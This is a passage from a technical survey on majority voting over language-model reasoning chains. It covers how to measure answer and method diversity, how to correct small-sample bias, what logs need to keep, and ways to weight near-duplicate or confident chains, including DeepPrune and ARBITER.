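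None of these measures shows how many samples a vote needs to settle on the most common answer. Suppose one question has two answers with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another has one answer at 0.7 and thirty at 0.01 each. The effective number of answers is about 2 for both. A vote over five samples picks the most common answer to the second question about 97% of the time, but a vote on the first needs nearly 7,000 samples to reach 95%. *When More Sampling Hurts* recommends drawing samples "on the order of the effective answer count", but this rule fails on the first question because the gap between the top two answers is small.

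The effective number of answers is also easy to mistake for the effective number of votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studies groups of up to 30 agents and puts the agreement between agents' answers into the formula for correlated votes. In the ten-chain example, 18 of the 45 pairs of chains match, a share of 0.4, so the formula gives $10/(1+9\times0.4)=2.17$, which is the same as the effective number of answers.

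Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that a set of independent samples has an effective size equal to the number of samples. Yet the curve they fit to independent answers on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, gives 30 agents an effective size of only about 4.7. That figure describes how widely the answers spread. It fell to about 1.8 when the agents influenced one another by debating before the vote.

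### Bias in small samples

All of these counts tend to be too low when there are few samples. The distinct count misses answers that haven't appeared yet, and the effective number tends to be too low because chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the true probabilities. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.46, but the squared shares in ten samples sum to 0.514 on average. That corresponds to an effective number of 1.95 answers instead of 2.17.

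Comparing pairs of different samples removes most of this bias. If $n_a$ of $n$ samples give answer $a$, the share of matching pairs is

$$\hat s = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which on average equals the true sum of squared probabilities. (The collision index applies the same formula to wrong samples only.) In the ten-chain example, $\hat s$ is 0.4, so the estimated number of answers is $1/0.4=2.5$. The reciprocal still has some bias and is infinite when no two samples match, so it is sensible to report $\hat s$ as well.

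The bias is small in large samples. Bay and Yearick's median of about 13 effective answers comes from 256 samples per question, and the pair-based formula would raise a value of 13 only to about 13.6. With ten samples, however, a question with 13 effective answers would typically appear to have about six.

Entropy has the same problem. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed et al., 2025) corrects it with a method ecologists use to allow for unseen species. By the Good–Turing formula, if $f_1$ answers appear exactly once in $n$ samples, the answers seen so far account for about $1-f_1/n$ of the total probability. In the ten-chain example, only C appears once, so about 10% of the probability may belong to unseen answers. The Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure to adjust the entropy, which raises its exponential from 2.45 to 2.88.

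Converting the missing 10% into a number of answers is harder. McCabe and colleagues divide the distinct count by 0.9, which gives 3.33, but the missing 10% could equally be ten rare answers with a probability of 1% each. The formula also fails when every answer is different, so they combine it with an estimate based on how similar the answers are in meaning.

They tested three entropy estimates on ten samples per question, using an estimate from 100 samples as the reference. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the uncorrected entropy always had the largest average squared error and their combined method the smallest. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error for Gemma 3 12B was 1.79 without correction, 1.10 with Chao–Shen and 0.69 with the combined method.

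### Comparing the wording

Text-level measures start by comparing two whole chains. N-gram distance is the share of short word sequences that the two chains do not have in common. Embedding distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two chains' embeddings. Both distances are zero for exact copies.

The average distance over all pairs doesn't show whether the chains form groups. Suppose four chains form two pairs of exact copies, with no similarity between the pairs. The average similarity is one third, the same as if every chain were one-third similar to every other. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the Vendi score, which is 2 for the copied pairs and 3.46 for the evenly similar chains.

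Friedman and Dieng introduced the score in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number of dissimilar items. To calculate it, put the similarities of $n$ samples in a matrix with ones on the diagonal, divide the matrix by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which sum to 1. The score is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The Vendi Score ranges from 1 for identical samples to $n$ for completely dissimilar ones. If similarity is 1 for chains with the same answer and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the vote shares and the score is the exponential of their entropy, which is 2.45 in the ten-chain example. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this link to the other Hill numbers. If similarity instead reflects wording, and is 1 between the five nearly identical chains and 0 for every other pair, the score is 4.47.

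The effective rank of a set of reasoning paths is not the same as its effective number of votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that $K$ paths with pairwise correlation $\rho$ have an effective rank of $K/(1+(K-1)\rho^2)$, which is the order-2 version of the Vendi score. The formula for the effective number of votes replaces $\rho^2$ with the correlation between the paths' correctness. With eight paths and both correlations at 0.3, the effective rank is 4.9 and the effective number of votes is 2.6.

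Vendi scores also depend heavily on the similarity function. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) removed the problem statement and the final answer from each chain, embedded the rest and measured similarity as $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $\sigma$ is 0.166. The average score was about 63 when the model received different concepts to work from. With this $\sigma$, if embeddings have length 1, two chains with a cosine similarity of 0.9 get a similarity of only 0.03, so the score counts them as almost entirely different. The score of 63 is therefore not comparable with one based on cosine similarity.

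The score also depends on sample size. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that scores with this kind of similarity function, called a Gaussian kernel, had not converged at the sample sizes researchers normally use. Comparisons therefore need sets of equal size and the same kernel. The choice of embedding model may matter less for rankings. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, the same method ranked first under all five embedding models, although the task was to generate ideas rather than solve problems.

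A high diversity score may also reflect unstable or incorrect reasoning, as *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) warns. The paper found that every base model had higher Vendi scores than the version trained to follow instructions.

### Counting methods

Text measures are poor at detecting whether two solutions use different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people with engineering backgrounds to compare 80 pairs of correct solutions to competition problems. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

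A model then reworded solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$. These small changes left solutions with the same approach farther apart, by both n-gram and embedding distance, than solutions with different approaches. Some solutions with different approaches also scored as similar, because correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever the method. On a typical problem, about 61% of the words overlapped.

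*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) found a similar weakness in using embeddings to measure the diversity of training data. It compared a dataset that had many different problems and few fictional personas with one that had few problems and many personas. The embedding-based Vendi score was higher for the second, but a model trained on the first performed better. A version of the score based on gradients, the changes each example would make to a model during training, was higher for the first.

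More elaborate text measures are not necessarily better. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) uses a language model to break two solutions into steps, then matches each step to the closest one in the other solution and averages the distances. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this measure did no better than counting shared pairs of words.

Researchers often ask a language model to compare the methods. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) has a model rate from 0 to 10 how much a set of 32 solutions varies in logic, formulas and overall approach. Such ratings can rank sets, but they don't show how many methods a set contains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts the valid strategies and compares them with human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving community. This comparison also shows what share of the known strategies a model finds.

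Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, including 62 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but only six of the 16 disputed pairs. The model is therefore reliable on clear cases, but the boundary between methods is partly a matter of convention. In early trials the model split groups too readily, so they instructed it in the final prompt to merge groups when in doubt.

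Larger samples reveal more methods, so counts need a common sample size. If $M$ solutions fall into groups of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_k$, the expected number of groups in a random subset of $N$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\binom{M-n_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right).$$

In the ten-chain example, five chains share one method and the other five each use a different one, for six methods in total. Five chains drawn at random would contain 3.5 different methods on average. The same formula gives an average of 2.4 different answers.

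By this measure, small models use few approaches. Lee and colleagues found an average of 2.3 approaches in 16 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, and about 1.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for varied wording did not raise the average, which was about 1.6. Most of the extra variety in wording was among solutions that used the same approach.

The next table adds an eleventh chain for A to the example. The paraphrase rewords one of the five nearly identical chains and has a similarity of 0.8 to them, while the chain that uses a new method resembles none of the existing ones.

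| Measure | Ten chains | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | New method added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.45 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Vendi score of the wording | 4.47 | 4.14 | 4.63 | 5.29 |
| Distinct methods | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Answer-based measures count each of the three additions as one more vote for A. The Vendi score rises when the paraphrase is added, even though the reasoning is the same. The method count rises only when the new method is added, provided the judge recognises that the paraphrase repeats an existing method.

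### Whether diversity predicts the gain from voting

When samples are drawn independently from one model, how often they differ in correctness depends only on the success rate. If that rate is $q$, exactly one of two samples is right with probability $2q(1-q)$. This probability is 0.48 whether the success rate is 0.4 or 0.6, but with two possible answers, a majority vote over many samples would be wrong at 0.4 and right at 0.6.

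Measures of correctness could be more informative when different models vote together. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, used MMLU-Pro to test five such measures on all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models. In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right, but the vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups.

Most of the measures tracked accuracy. One was the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, averaged over the pairs in a group. It ranked the groups almost exactly as their average error rate did (rank correlation 0.99). When Kim controlled for the best and average accuracy in each group, the measure's correlation with the gain from voting changed from −0.65, which seems to suggest that diversity hurts, to +0.34. With a more flexible control, it shrank to +0.09.

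Only the share of questions that two models both get wrong had a stable relationship with the gain. More shared errors went with a smaller gain. The correlation was −0.43 after the same control and ranged from −0.18 to −0.57 in other tests. This share was only slightly better than guessing at identifying the groups whose vote would beat their best member.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of using different approaches more directly. They took 469 problems that each had at least three workable approaches and prompted models to follow particular ones. For each problem, they formed sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. They kept the average accuracy of a single solution the same in each kind of set. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote, in per cent.

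| Model and source of approaches | One approach | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, from GPT-5.2 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, from GPT-5.2 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, from GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, its own | 67.4 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The gains are substantial, but the single-approach sets are a weak baseline. All 16 solutions in such a set follow one randomly chosen plan, so a bad plan affects every vote. This correlates the votes within a question, as a shared prefix does, and using more plans reduces the correlation. In ordinary self-consistency, the method is sampled separately for each chain. The experiment shows that voting works less well when all the votes depend on one method, but does not establish whether the number of methods in ordinary samples predicts the gain from voting.

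### What logs need to keep

Many logs record only whether each response was correct. That is enough to calculate single-sample accuracy and coverage, but not the accuracy of a plurality vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct. A vote among nine randomly chosen responses is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

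Correctness labels limit the possible accuracy of a majority vote to a range, and extra information narrows that range. Gui and colleagues calculated it for majority votes over nine responses on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, using four configurations of recent open models. With labels alone, the lowest and highest possible accuracy were 16 to 33 percentage points apart. Recording how many responses had no usable answer reduced the gap to between 11 and 21 points, and adding the number of answer options reduced it to between 8 and 14. Even then, it was impossible to tell from the logs whether votes over 17 responses were more accurate on average than votes over nine, because the true gains were at most 0.56 points.

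If the log contains the count of every answer, the Plurality-U algorithm can calculate the exact average accuracy over every possible subset of $k$ stored responses without listing the subsets. For each possible number $r$ of correct responses in the subset, it goes through the wrong answers one at a time. It counts the ways to fill the other $k-r$ places so that no wrong answer has more than $r$ votes, and tracks how many wrong answers tie with the correct one. If $t$ of them tie, the correct answer gets a credit of $1/(t+1)$. The algorithm then adds the credits over all subsets and divides by the number of subsets.

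Suppose A is correct in the ten-chain example and the vote uses five chains, so there are 252 possible subsets. A wins every subset that contains at least three of its chains. There are 120 subsets with exactly three, since there are 20 ways to choose A's chains and six ways to choose the other two, and 66 subsets with four or five. With two chains, A can only tie, which happens in the 45 subsets that also have two chains for B and the one for C. Counting each tie as half a win, A's total is 208.5 out of 252, or 82.7%. If B is the correct answer, the same calculation gives 17.3%.

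The result is also an unbiased estimate of accuracy on fresh samples if the stored samples are independent draws. One pool of 80 responses can therefore give estimates for every vote size up to 80, and the calculation is usually faster than averaging over 2,000 random subsets.

The exact figure still depends on how the program reads the answers. On MATH-500, Gui and colleagues found that the nine-vote accuracy of a small Qwen model fell from 54.9% to 37.4% when they accepted only boxed answers instead of using a mathematical parser. On one problem, even the parser counted four votes for 11/2 separately from nine for 5.5. On older logs with many unusable responses, counting those responses as votes for the same wrong answer instead of ignoring them lowered accuracy by up to 49 points.

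### A protocol for measuring diversity

A study that compares sampling methods can avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

1. Draw the same number of samples per question under every setting, and record the model version, prompt, temperature, random seeds and any text the samples share. None of the logs that Gui and colleagues used included seeds, so nobody can check from them whether the draws were independent.
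2. Choose the parser and the rules for merging answers without using the answer key. Store the full text, the count of each merged answer, the number of unusable responses and the correctness labels.
3. For answers, report the share of matching pairs and the effective number it implies. Report the collision index separately, because only the scattering of wrong answers helps the vote.
4. For wording, report the number of exact copies and a Vendi score, together with the embedding model, the kernel and the sample size.
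5. For methods, report the expected number in a fixed number of chains, separately for correct and wrong ones. Check the judge against people on similar problems, and do not use a judge that also provided training rewards. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to satisfy one judge, that judge's count of approaches fell by 18%, while an independent judge's count fell by 38%.
6. Next to these figures, give single-sample accuracy, coverage and the exact voting accuracy for several vote sizes.

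To test whether a diversity measure predicts the gain from voting, researchers should compare questions with similar success rates, because otherwise the measure may only reflect difficulty. They should also check the prediction on questions they did not use to develop the measure.

Bay and Yearick propose, but have not run, a larger test of whether more diverse sampling raises the accuracy at which majority voting levels off. The test would use one model and at least 200 problems, with 256 or more samples per problem at each of several settings. The settings would vary the temperature, the prompts and the nucleus cutoff, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. For each setting, researchers would measure the effective number of answers, the correlation between answers and the accuracy plateau. Bay and Yearick predict that the plateau will be higher where the effective number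 is higher. If the plateau stays the same, diversity does not have the effect they expect.

Their prediction does not follow from the modal ceiling, which depends only on whether the most common answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.5 and two wrong answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a higher temperature changes these to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. The effective number of answers rises from 2.6 to 3.0, but the correct answer is no longer the most common. More diversity helps only if it lowers the probability of the leading wrong answer more than that of the correct one.

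The test should also count the questions whose most common answer changes from wrong to right and those that change the other way. Two hundred questions may be too few to detect a small effect. If 12 changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, accuracy would rise by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

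## Giving near-duplicates less weight

If a program can measure how similar two chains are, it can use that similarity to adjust the vote. The crudest way is to delete near-duplicates. A smoother way is to keep every chain but split weight among similar ones.

### Clone-proof weights

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) develop a general theory of how to divide a total weight of 1 among a finite set of items, given the distance between each pair. Their main application is combining a model's scores on many tasks into one benchmark score. If a benchmark's designer adds ten tasks that closely resemble an existing one, a plain average favours models that are good at that kind of task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also suggest using the weights for unbalanced training data, for questionnaires about political opinions, and for networks where one person can create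 many fake identities.

They look for rules that meet five requirements:

1. Every item has a positive weight.
2. Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
3. Items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
4. Moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
5. Adding a near-copy of an item barely changes the weights of items beyond a fixed distance from it.

Requiring a group's total weight to stay the same when it gains a near-copy would conflict with the second and third requirements. Suppose one item is far from two others that are close together. Symmetry and this extra requirement give the distant item about 1/2 and the other two about 1/4 each. If one of the close pair splits into two even closer copies, the copies get 1/8 each and their neighbour keeps 1/4, although all three are very close together and should have nearly equal weights. Berriaud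 and Wattenhofer therefore let a group's total change a little.

Their construction draws a ball of radius $r$ around each item. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the items whose balls contain it. If $B_i$ is the ball around item $i$, $U$ is the region that all the balls cover together, and $n(z)$ is the number of balls that contain location $z$, the weight of item $i$ is

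$$w_i = \frac{1}{\operatorname{vol}(U)}\int_{B_i}\frac{dz}{n(z)}.$$

They prove that this rule meets all five requirements when distance is measured in a straight line. The number of regions in an exact calculation can double with each extra item, so they estimate the weights from random locations. For ten items, their bound requires about 117,000 locations per item to get every weight within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

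In the ten-chain example, suppose the five nearly identical chains for A lie at almost the same point and every other pair of chains is more than two radii apart. The five share one ball and each of the other chains has its own, making six balls. A gets 2/6 of the weight, B gets 3/6 and C gets 1/6, so B wins. B also wins when a program deletes four of the five chains.

With a smaller radius, the five balls overlap less. A wins once they cover more than twice the volume of one ball. If they don't overlap at all, the result is an ordinary vote. The winner therefore depends on the distance measure and the radius, both of which the user has to choose.

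Choosing a radius is harder for text embeddings, which often have hundreds of dimensions. With 384 dimensions, two balls whose centres are a fifth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume. If near-copies are 0.1 apart and other chains are 1 apart, a radius of 1 gives near-copies an overlap of about a third. A radius of 5 raises the overlap between near-copies to 84%, while the overlap between other chains is about 5%.

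### When similarity justifies a discount

Berriaud and Wattenhofer make no assumptions about how the items arose, and allow that someone may have chosen them to manipulate the result. This suits a benchmark, where the number of similar tasks reflects the designer's choices. But when reasoning chains are sampled independently, the number of similar chains reflects how probable that reasoning is, so giving them less weight changes what the vote estimates.

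Like deletion, a discount makes sense when similarity is evidence of copying. A program that records which chains it copied does not need to compare their texts, so clone-proof weights are more useful when there are no such records. For example, several people may contribute chains, and one of them may have submitted the same solution many times. Even then, if the distance is based on wording, a contributor could avoid the discount by rewording each copy.

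Comparing whole chains can also penalise a correct answer. If two nearly identical chains reach different answers, they are treated as near-duplicates and each answer gets half a vote. Comparing chains only with others that reach the same answer avoids this problem.

### Clone-robust preference learning

Clone-proof weights fit more naturally when the near-copies are candidates. Developers often train models on human preferences by asking people to compare pairs of responses. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed weighting the responses to limit the effect of near-copies. As Berriaud and Wattenhofer describe the method, each response's weight is the share of the space occupied by its Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other response.

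Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that Voronoi weighting can give near-copies very different weights. They are promoting a rival method, but a simple example supports their objection. Suppose three responses lie at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 on a line from 0 to 1. Their Voronoi weights are 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%, because the middle response is the closest one only for points between 0.495 and 0.505. Overlapping balls with a radius of 0.1 give weights of 34%, 32% and 34%.

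A Voronoi weight also grows with the empty space around a response and depends on where the user draws the outer boundary. If reasoning chains were weighted this way, the oddest chain could get the most weight. With overlapping balls, an isolated chain never counts for more than one ball.

### DeepPrune

In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) use similarity to reduce the computation needed for sampling. They drew 16 chains per question from four reasoning models and compared the final answers of every pair of chains that produced a valid answer. The answers matched in 82% of about 120,000 pairs. The match rate ranged from 76% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 94% for GLM-4.5-Air.

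The share of matching pairs does not measure waste, so it does not support their conclusion that more than 80% of the computation is wasted. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, 82% of pairs match, and those matches are how the vote identifies the leading answer. A smaller sample might have found the same winner, but how much smaller depends on the gap between the top two answers.

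To save tokens, a program has to predict which chains will agree before they finish. Tu and colleagues began by comparing embeddings of each chain's first 700 tokens. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a pair with the same final answer gets a higher similarity score than a pair with different answers. The AUROC was 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.66 when they asked a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to compare the openings.

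DeepPrune therefore uses a specially trained judge:

1. Tu and colleagues train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on pairs of partial chains, labelled by whether their final answers match. The best version sees each chain up to its 25th "reasoning word", such as "wait" or "thus". Because about 80% of the pairs match, the training gives extra weight to pairs that don't.
2. For a new question, the program starts many chains and pauses them early. It takes the chains one at a time and has the judge compare each with up to 20 members of every existing group.
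3. If the average score for the best-matching group is above 0.5, the chain joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one, up to a limit of 16 groups.
4. The program finishes up to 20 chains from the largest group, abandons the rest and takes a majority vote. If every group has only one member, it distrusts the judge and finishes 32 randomly chosen chains instead.

The trained judge's average AUROC was 0.87 in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 0.71. Both figures may overstate how well the judge distinguishes chains for the same question. Iwase and colleagues warn that a method can also raise its score pooled across questions by recognising which questions are easy. A judge that predicted agreement on every easy question and disagreement on every hard one could score well without being able to sort the chains for any single question.

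DeepPrune lets near-duplicates keep their voting power. It picks the largest group, so each predicted duplicate still counts as support. With a perfect judge, the ten-chain example would produce groups of six, three and one, and DeepPrune would finish the six chains for A and return A.

Tu and colleagues also tried keeping only one chain from each group. For Qwen3-32B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the kept chains included a correct answer on only 70% of them, so no vote among those chains could have scored above 70%. Voting within the largest group scored 90%. The judge had evidently grouped chains with different answers together, and finishing several chains from one group made up for some of these mistakes. With a stricter threshold of 0.75, the kept chains included a correct answer on 96.7% of the problems.

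The next table compares DeepPrune with an ordinary vote over 512 chains. The last column shows roughly how many ordinary chains the same number of tokens would produce.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Vote over 512 chains | DeepPrune | Chains at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 88.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 91.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 43 |
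| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 76.7% | 66.2% | 63.1% | 119 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.4% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 91.4% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 79.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 105 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 82.2% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 52.5% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 245 |

These savings differ from the 65.7% to 88.5% in the abstract. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the largest gain comes from only three problems. Accuracy fell by two and three points in the two tests on GPQA-Diamond.

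The main weakness of the comparison is its baseline, a vote over 512 chains, which is far more than most questions need. Drawing only 45 chains would also have saved 91% of the tokens. Tu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this smaller vote, so the results do not show that predicting duplicates works better than sampling less. Running the judge also takes extra compute, which matters more when the reasoning model is small.

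### Weighting by similarity

Some methods instead give similar chains more weight. Latent Self-Consistency, for example, scores each response by its closeness to the others, so near-duplicates raise one another's scores.

Suppose the five nearly identical chains in the ten-chain example have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. If each vote is weighted by the chain's average similarity to the other nine, A's share rises from 60% to 73%. Clone-proof weights instead lowered it from 60% to 33%. One can therefore use the same similarities to raise or lower the weight of near-duplicates, depending on whether one takes similarity as a sign of reliability or of copying.

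There is little evidence that the coherence of a model's internal activations is a good sign of reliability. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) scored chains by how coherent these activations were as the model wrote them. On GSM8K, this and related methods raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points over an ordinary vote. The researchers found that activation patterns can show how firmly a model has settled on an answer but not whether the answer is right.

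### Weighting by confidence

A model's confidence in each chain is another possible weight. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a chain of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, self-certainty is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr),$$

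where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. They rank the $N$ chains from most to least confident and give the chain at rank $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$. Setting $p$ to 0 gives an ordinary vote, and a larger $p$ gives confident chains more influence.

In one example, six chains are ranked by confidence. The first ends in 12.5, the next two in 64, the correct answer, and the last three in 50. An ordinary vote returns 50. With $p=1$, 12.5 gets 6 points, 64 gets 9 and 50 gets 6, so 64 wins.

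These gains were small overall. With 64 samples from Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.1% at $p=1.2$ but fell to 60.0% at $p=2$. Across four benchmarks, the best setting raised the average from 56.2% to 56.5%. Choosing the most confident chain without a vote was much worse, at 56.7% on MATH with 64 samples.

This method does not correct for copies either. Exact copies have the same self-certainty, so they are ranked together and gain or lose influence as a group. In the ten-chain example with $p=1$, if the five nearly identical chains rank last and the three chains that answer B rank first, B wins by 27 points to at most 22. If the five rank first, they alone get 40 of the 55 points.

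In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi tested confidence weighting more broadly. He compared seven weighting methods with an ordinary vote over eight samples, using eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 comparisons in all. Six methods each used one kind of signal, such as token probabilities or the length of the chain, and the seventh combined all six.

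No method was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

The weighted and ordinary votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which implies an average gain of about 0.2 percentage points. This is close to the 0.4-point gain in Kang and colleagues' averages, for which they chose the best of several exponents. Both studies are therefore compatible with a very small benefit, which would probably be too small to detect in Althoubi's individual comparisons of at most 500 questions each.

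Higher confidence can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi fitted a predictor to all six signals, and in it a higher probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of an answer from Qwen3-8B with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. Iwase and colleagues compared correct and wrong chains for the same question and found that, with Ministral3-14B, the wrong chains usually had higher self-certainty on all four benchmarks.

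Their own signal, prefix consistency, best distinguished correct chains from wrong ones in 15 of 20 model-benchmark combinations. An answer that recurs when the model regenerates the end of its chain counts two to eight times as much as one that appears only once. This method therefore treats agreement with a near-duplicate as evidence for the answer.

Althoubi's tests cover weighting but not filtering, where a program drops low-confidence chains or stops them early. Tu and colleagues quote published results for a filtering method called DeepConf. Its more aggressive setting used 53% to 81% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 chains. Accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons, by as much as 5.8 percentage points, and fell in the other two by a point or less. Filtering can change a result more than mild weighting because it can remove most of the votes for a leading answer.

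### ARBITER

ARBITER starts with an ordinary vote and switches to the runner-up only if additional evidence from the same model outweighs the original lead. Cai and colleagues chose this cautious approach after many bolder ones failed. When they asked Qwen3-4B to review its own solutions to GSM8K problems, for example, the vote's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.1%.

The method first draws 24 chains and finds the two most common answers. The model then describes the interpretation of the question behind each answer, including the quantity asked for and the units used. Next, the method draws 24 "framed" solutions, in which the model states an interpretation before solving the problem, and about four "guided" ones, in which it tests one of the interpretations by solving the problem again.

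Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the original votes for the leader and the runner-up, $f_1$ and $f_2$ their framed votes, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their guided votes. The program calculates

$$\Delta = \log\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\log\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\log\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1},$$

where $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of framed and guided attempts that end in one of the two answers. It switches to the runner-up if $\Delta$ is above zero. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

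In one case, the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer. The framed solutions favoured the correct answer by 13 to 8 and the guided ones by 4 to 0. With 24 framed and four guided attempts, the three terms are −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, so $\Delta$ is 0.66 and the program switches to the correct answer. Adding up all the votes would have kept the wrong answer, by 26 to 21.

The four guided solutions had more influence than the 24 original chains because the rule uses ratios instead of totals. Cai and colleagues wanted to stop a large amount of extra evidence from outweighing the original vote, since solutions from one model can share mistakes. Ten times as many framed solutions with the same split would raise their term only from 0.39 to 0.42. But the rule lets a few guided solutions decide the result. In the ten-chain example, a guided vote of three to one for B would overturn A's six-to-three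 lead if the framed solutions were evenly split.

The table compares the ordinary vote with ARBITER and with a perfect choice between the top two answers, which would need the answer key. "MMLU" refers only to that benchmark's high-school mathematics questions.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary vote | Best of top two | ARBITER | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 91.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 20 | 9 |
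| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 78.5% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 51.6% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.5% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 94.8% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 69.2% | 76.6% | 69.2% | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 96.1% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 6 | 2 |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 92.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4, MATH-500 | 73.0% | 78.2% | 73.2% | 5 | 4 |

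A perfect choice between the top two answers would have corrected 273 errors. ARBITER changed 168 answers, correcting 78 errors and introducing 35, while the other 55 changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain of 43 is about 16% of what was possible. Most of it came from Llama. For the other two models together, 30 corrections against 17 new errors could be due to chance. (The abstract gives about 82% for Llama on MMLU, but the main rule scored 80.0%.)

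Gathering the extra evidence more than doubles the number of solutions generated, from 24 to about 52, and the descriptions must be generated too. On GSM8K, increasing an ordinary vote to 56 chains, which takes a similar amount of computation, left accuracy the same for Llama and lowered it slightly for the other two models, as one would expect if the vote had already settled. Cai and colleagues did not run this comparison on the other benchmarks.

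Cai and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replacing Qwen3-4B's original GSM8K vote with a vote over the framed solutions. This was just as accurate, at 94.8%. But two variants of the framing prompts scored 94.3% and 93.7%, below the original vote, so the benefit depended on the prompts' wording.

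## Varying temperature, prompts and models

A program can leave the chains unweighted and instead change how it generates them, by raising the temperature, using different prompts or sampling from different models.

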